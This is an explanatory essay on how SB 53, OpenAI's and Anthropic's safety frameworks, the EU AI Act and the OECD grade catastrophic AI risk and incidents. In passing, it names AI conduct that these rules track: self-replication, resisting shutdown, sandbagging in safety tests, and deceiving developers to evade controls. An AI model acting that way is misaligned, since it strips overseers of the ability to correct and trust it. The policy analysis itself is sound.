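SB 53 uses the word "catastrophic" mainly to define which risks companies must assess and disclose. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. It must also publish summaries of its assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. These duties cost little compared with the harm of even a small disaster on the law's scale. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that the maximum civil penalty was $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill.

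SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A law that can keep a useful product off the market needs a stronger justification than one that imposes a lighter duty, so lawmakers have more reason to reserve that power for large harms.

A low threshold also lets regulators learn by trial and error, which Bostrom ruled out for existential risks. After an incident that kills 60 people, investigators can question witnesses and the company, and the causes may resemble those of a much larger disaster. Regulators who heard only about events with 10 million victims would miss most of the useful warnings.

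Companies also cannot reliably predict how much harm a danger will cause. A model that gives expert help with a pathogen might contribute to 60 deaths or 60 million, depending on the organism, the weather and how quickly doctors notice. With a threshold of 10 million deaths, a developer could argue that most attacks its model might assist would fall short. That argument is much harder to make when the threshold is 50, so assessors can concentrate on whether the model gives dangerous help at all.

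The disadvantage is that the category is very wide. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and one that killed all 8.2 billion people alive would both be catastrophic, although the second has 160 million times as many victims. This is range compression, the fault Cox found in risk matrices, on a much larger scale. The legislature stated in the law's findings that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the definition has no level above catastrophic.

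The law expressly allows a framework with several tiers, so a company can add levels of its own. OpenAI's reason for setting a high bar is therefore still a good reason for a company to keep a stricter definition alongside the legal one.

The figures may also be difficult to change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. Like the 2008 figures, the $1 billion is not adjusted for inflation.

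### Capability levels measure something else

Many company policies also define ranked levels with names like "High" and "Critical", but most of these levels describe what a model can do, not how severe the harm would be. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including Google DeepMind, which calls the thresholds in its framework "Critical Capability Levels".

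OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| **Cybersecurity** | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful weaknesses automatically | Finds and exploits unknown weaknesses in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
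| **AI self-improvement** | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI's High and Critical levels concern the same severity of harm, thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of a kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, but requires them during development for a Critical one.

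OpenAI's capability levels do not forecast casualties. A model at the High level for self-improvement might never hurt anyone, since an excellent research assistant is not dangerous in itself. OpenAI includes the level because faster AI research could produce new dangers before people have built defences. But OpenAI says a model at the Critical level for biology could help cause millions of deaths.

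In OpenAI's legal framework, Tier 2 and Tier 3 for biological and chemical threats repeat the descriptions of the High and Critical capability levels almost word for word, but the threshold for severe harm is lower, down from thousands of casualties to just over 50 deaths. OpenAI could lower this threshold without changing the capability levels because the levels measure the model's skills, which do not depend on how many deaths the company counts as severe.

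Anthropic's levels have changed meaning since 2023, when the company defined them by how close a model came to making a catastrophe possible. ASL-1 models, such as a program that only plays chess, obviously posed no such risk. ASL-2 models showed early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 models would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. The company left ASL-4 undefined. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026), and now uses the levels only for the safeguards on existing models.

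For future models, the policy sets thresholds such as the ability to automate AI research. One way to reach this threshold is for AI progress to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include that automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means achieving two years' improvement in one, which is 9 × 9 = 81 times. The calculation does not measure casualties or damage, so it cannot be used to place a risk on any of Bostrom's severity axes.

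Severity is one of five conditions that OpenAI uses to decide which capabilities to track. The danger must also be plausible, measurable, newly possible because of advanced AI, and either "instantaneous or irremediable". The last condition comes closest to Bostrom's interest in permanent harm, but an explosion with immediate effects meets it even if the affected city later recovers completely. A harm that develops slowly doesn't meet it as long as people could still put things right. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks might therefore not qualify until the damage had become impossible to repair.

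OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable is open to Bostrom and Ćirković's objection to studying only measurable risks. OpenAI deals with this by keeping a second list for dangers that it cannot yet test rigorously or that could weaken its defences against others. The list includes models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and models that deliberately underperform in safety tests. A danger on this list can still meet OpenAI's definition of severe.

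### Grading incidents after they happen

A capability level helps a company prepare for harm. Incident categories help officials respond once something has gone wrong, and they usually start much lower. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
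- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

An incident can count if it injures one person, and deception can count even if it hurts no one. The July 2025 draft also counted theft of model weights that injured no one. Legislators removed this, but Anthropic's 2026 proposals would restore it. The case for restoring it is good, because a thief could keep a stolen model for months before using it, and by then the developer would have lost the best chance to warn anyone.

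California has only one class of reportable incident but two reporting deadlines. A developer normally has 15 days, but it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline depends on urgency, so an incident that imminently threatens one person's life must be reported faster than one that has killed 60 people but poses no further danger.

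OpenAI's staff also rate the severity of incidents and decide which ones the law requires them to report. The company's public description of this process does not list the ratings, so outsiders cannot compare them with the legal categories.

Under the EU's AI Act, "serious incidents" include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, proposed terms that increase in severity from "AI incident" to "serious AI incident" to "AI disaster". An AI disaster disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

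| Scheme | Levels | Harm at the top | Separate level for irreversible or existential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | One | No upper limit | No |
| **EU AI Act** | One | No upper limit | No, though irreversible damage to infrastructure counts |
| **OECD** | Three for events that have caused harm | More than a community may be able to cope with | No |

The OECD's top level, like Bostrom's severity axis, depends on whether a group can cope with what has happened to it. But an event can count as a disaster on the OECD's scale even if it affects only one town, which may recover completely with outside help. A chemical leak that overwhelmed the local hospital would therefore have the same label as human extinction.

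It is reasonable to leave extinction off an incident scale, because nobody would survive to report it. That reason does not apply to permanent harms that people survive. If a model had copied itself onto computers around the world, could not be removed, and had so far injured one person, California would require its developer to report a critical safety incident. An injury from a model that engineers switched off a minute later would fall into the same category.
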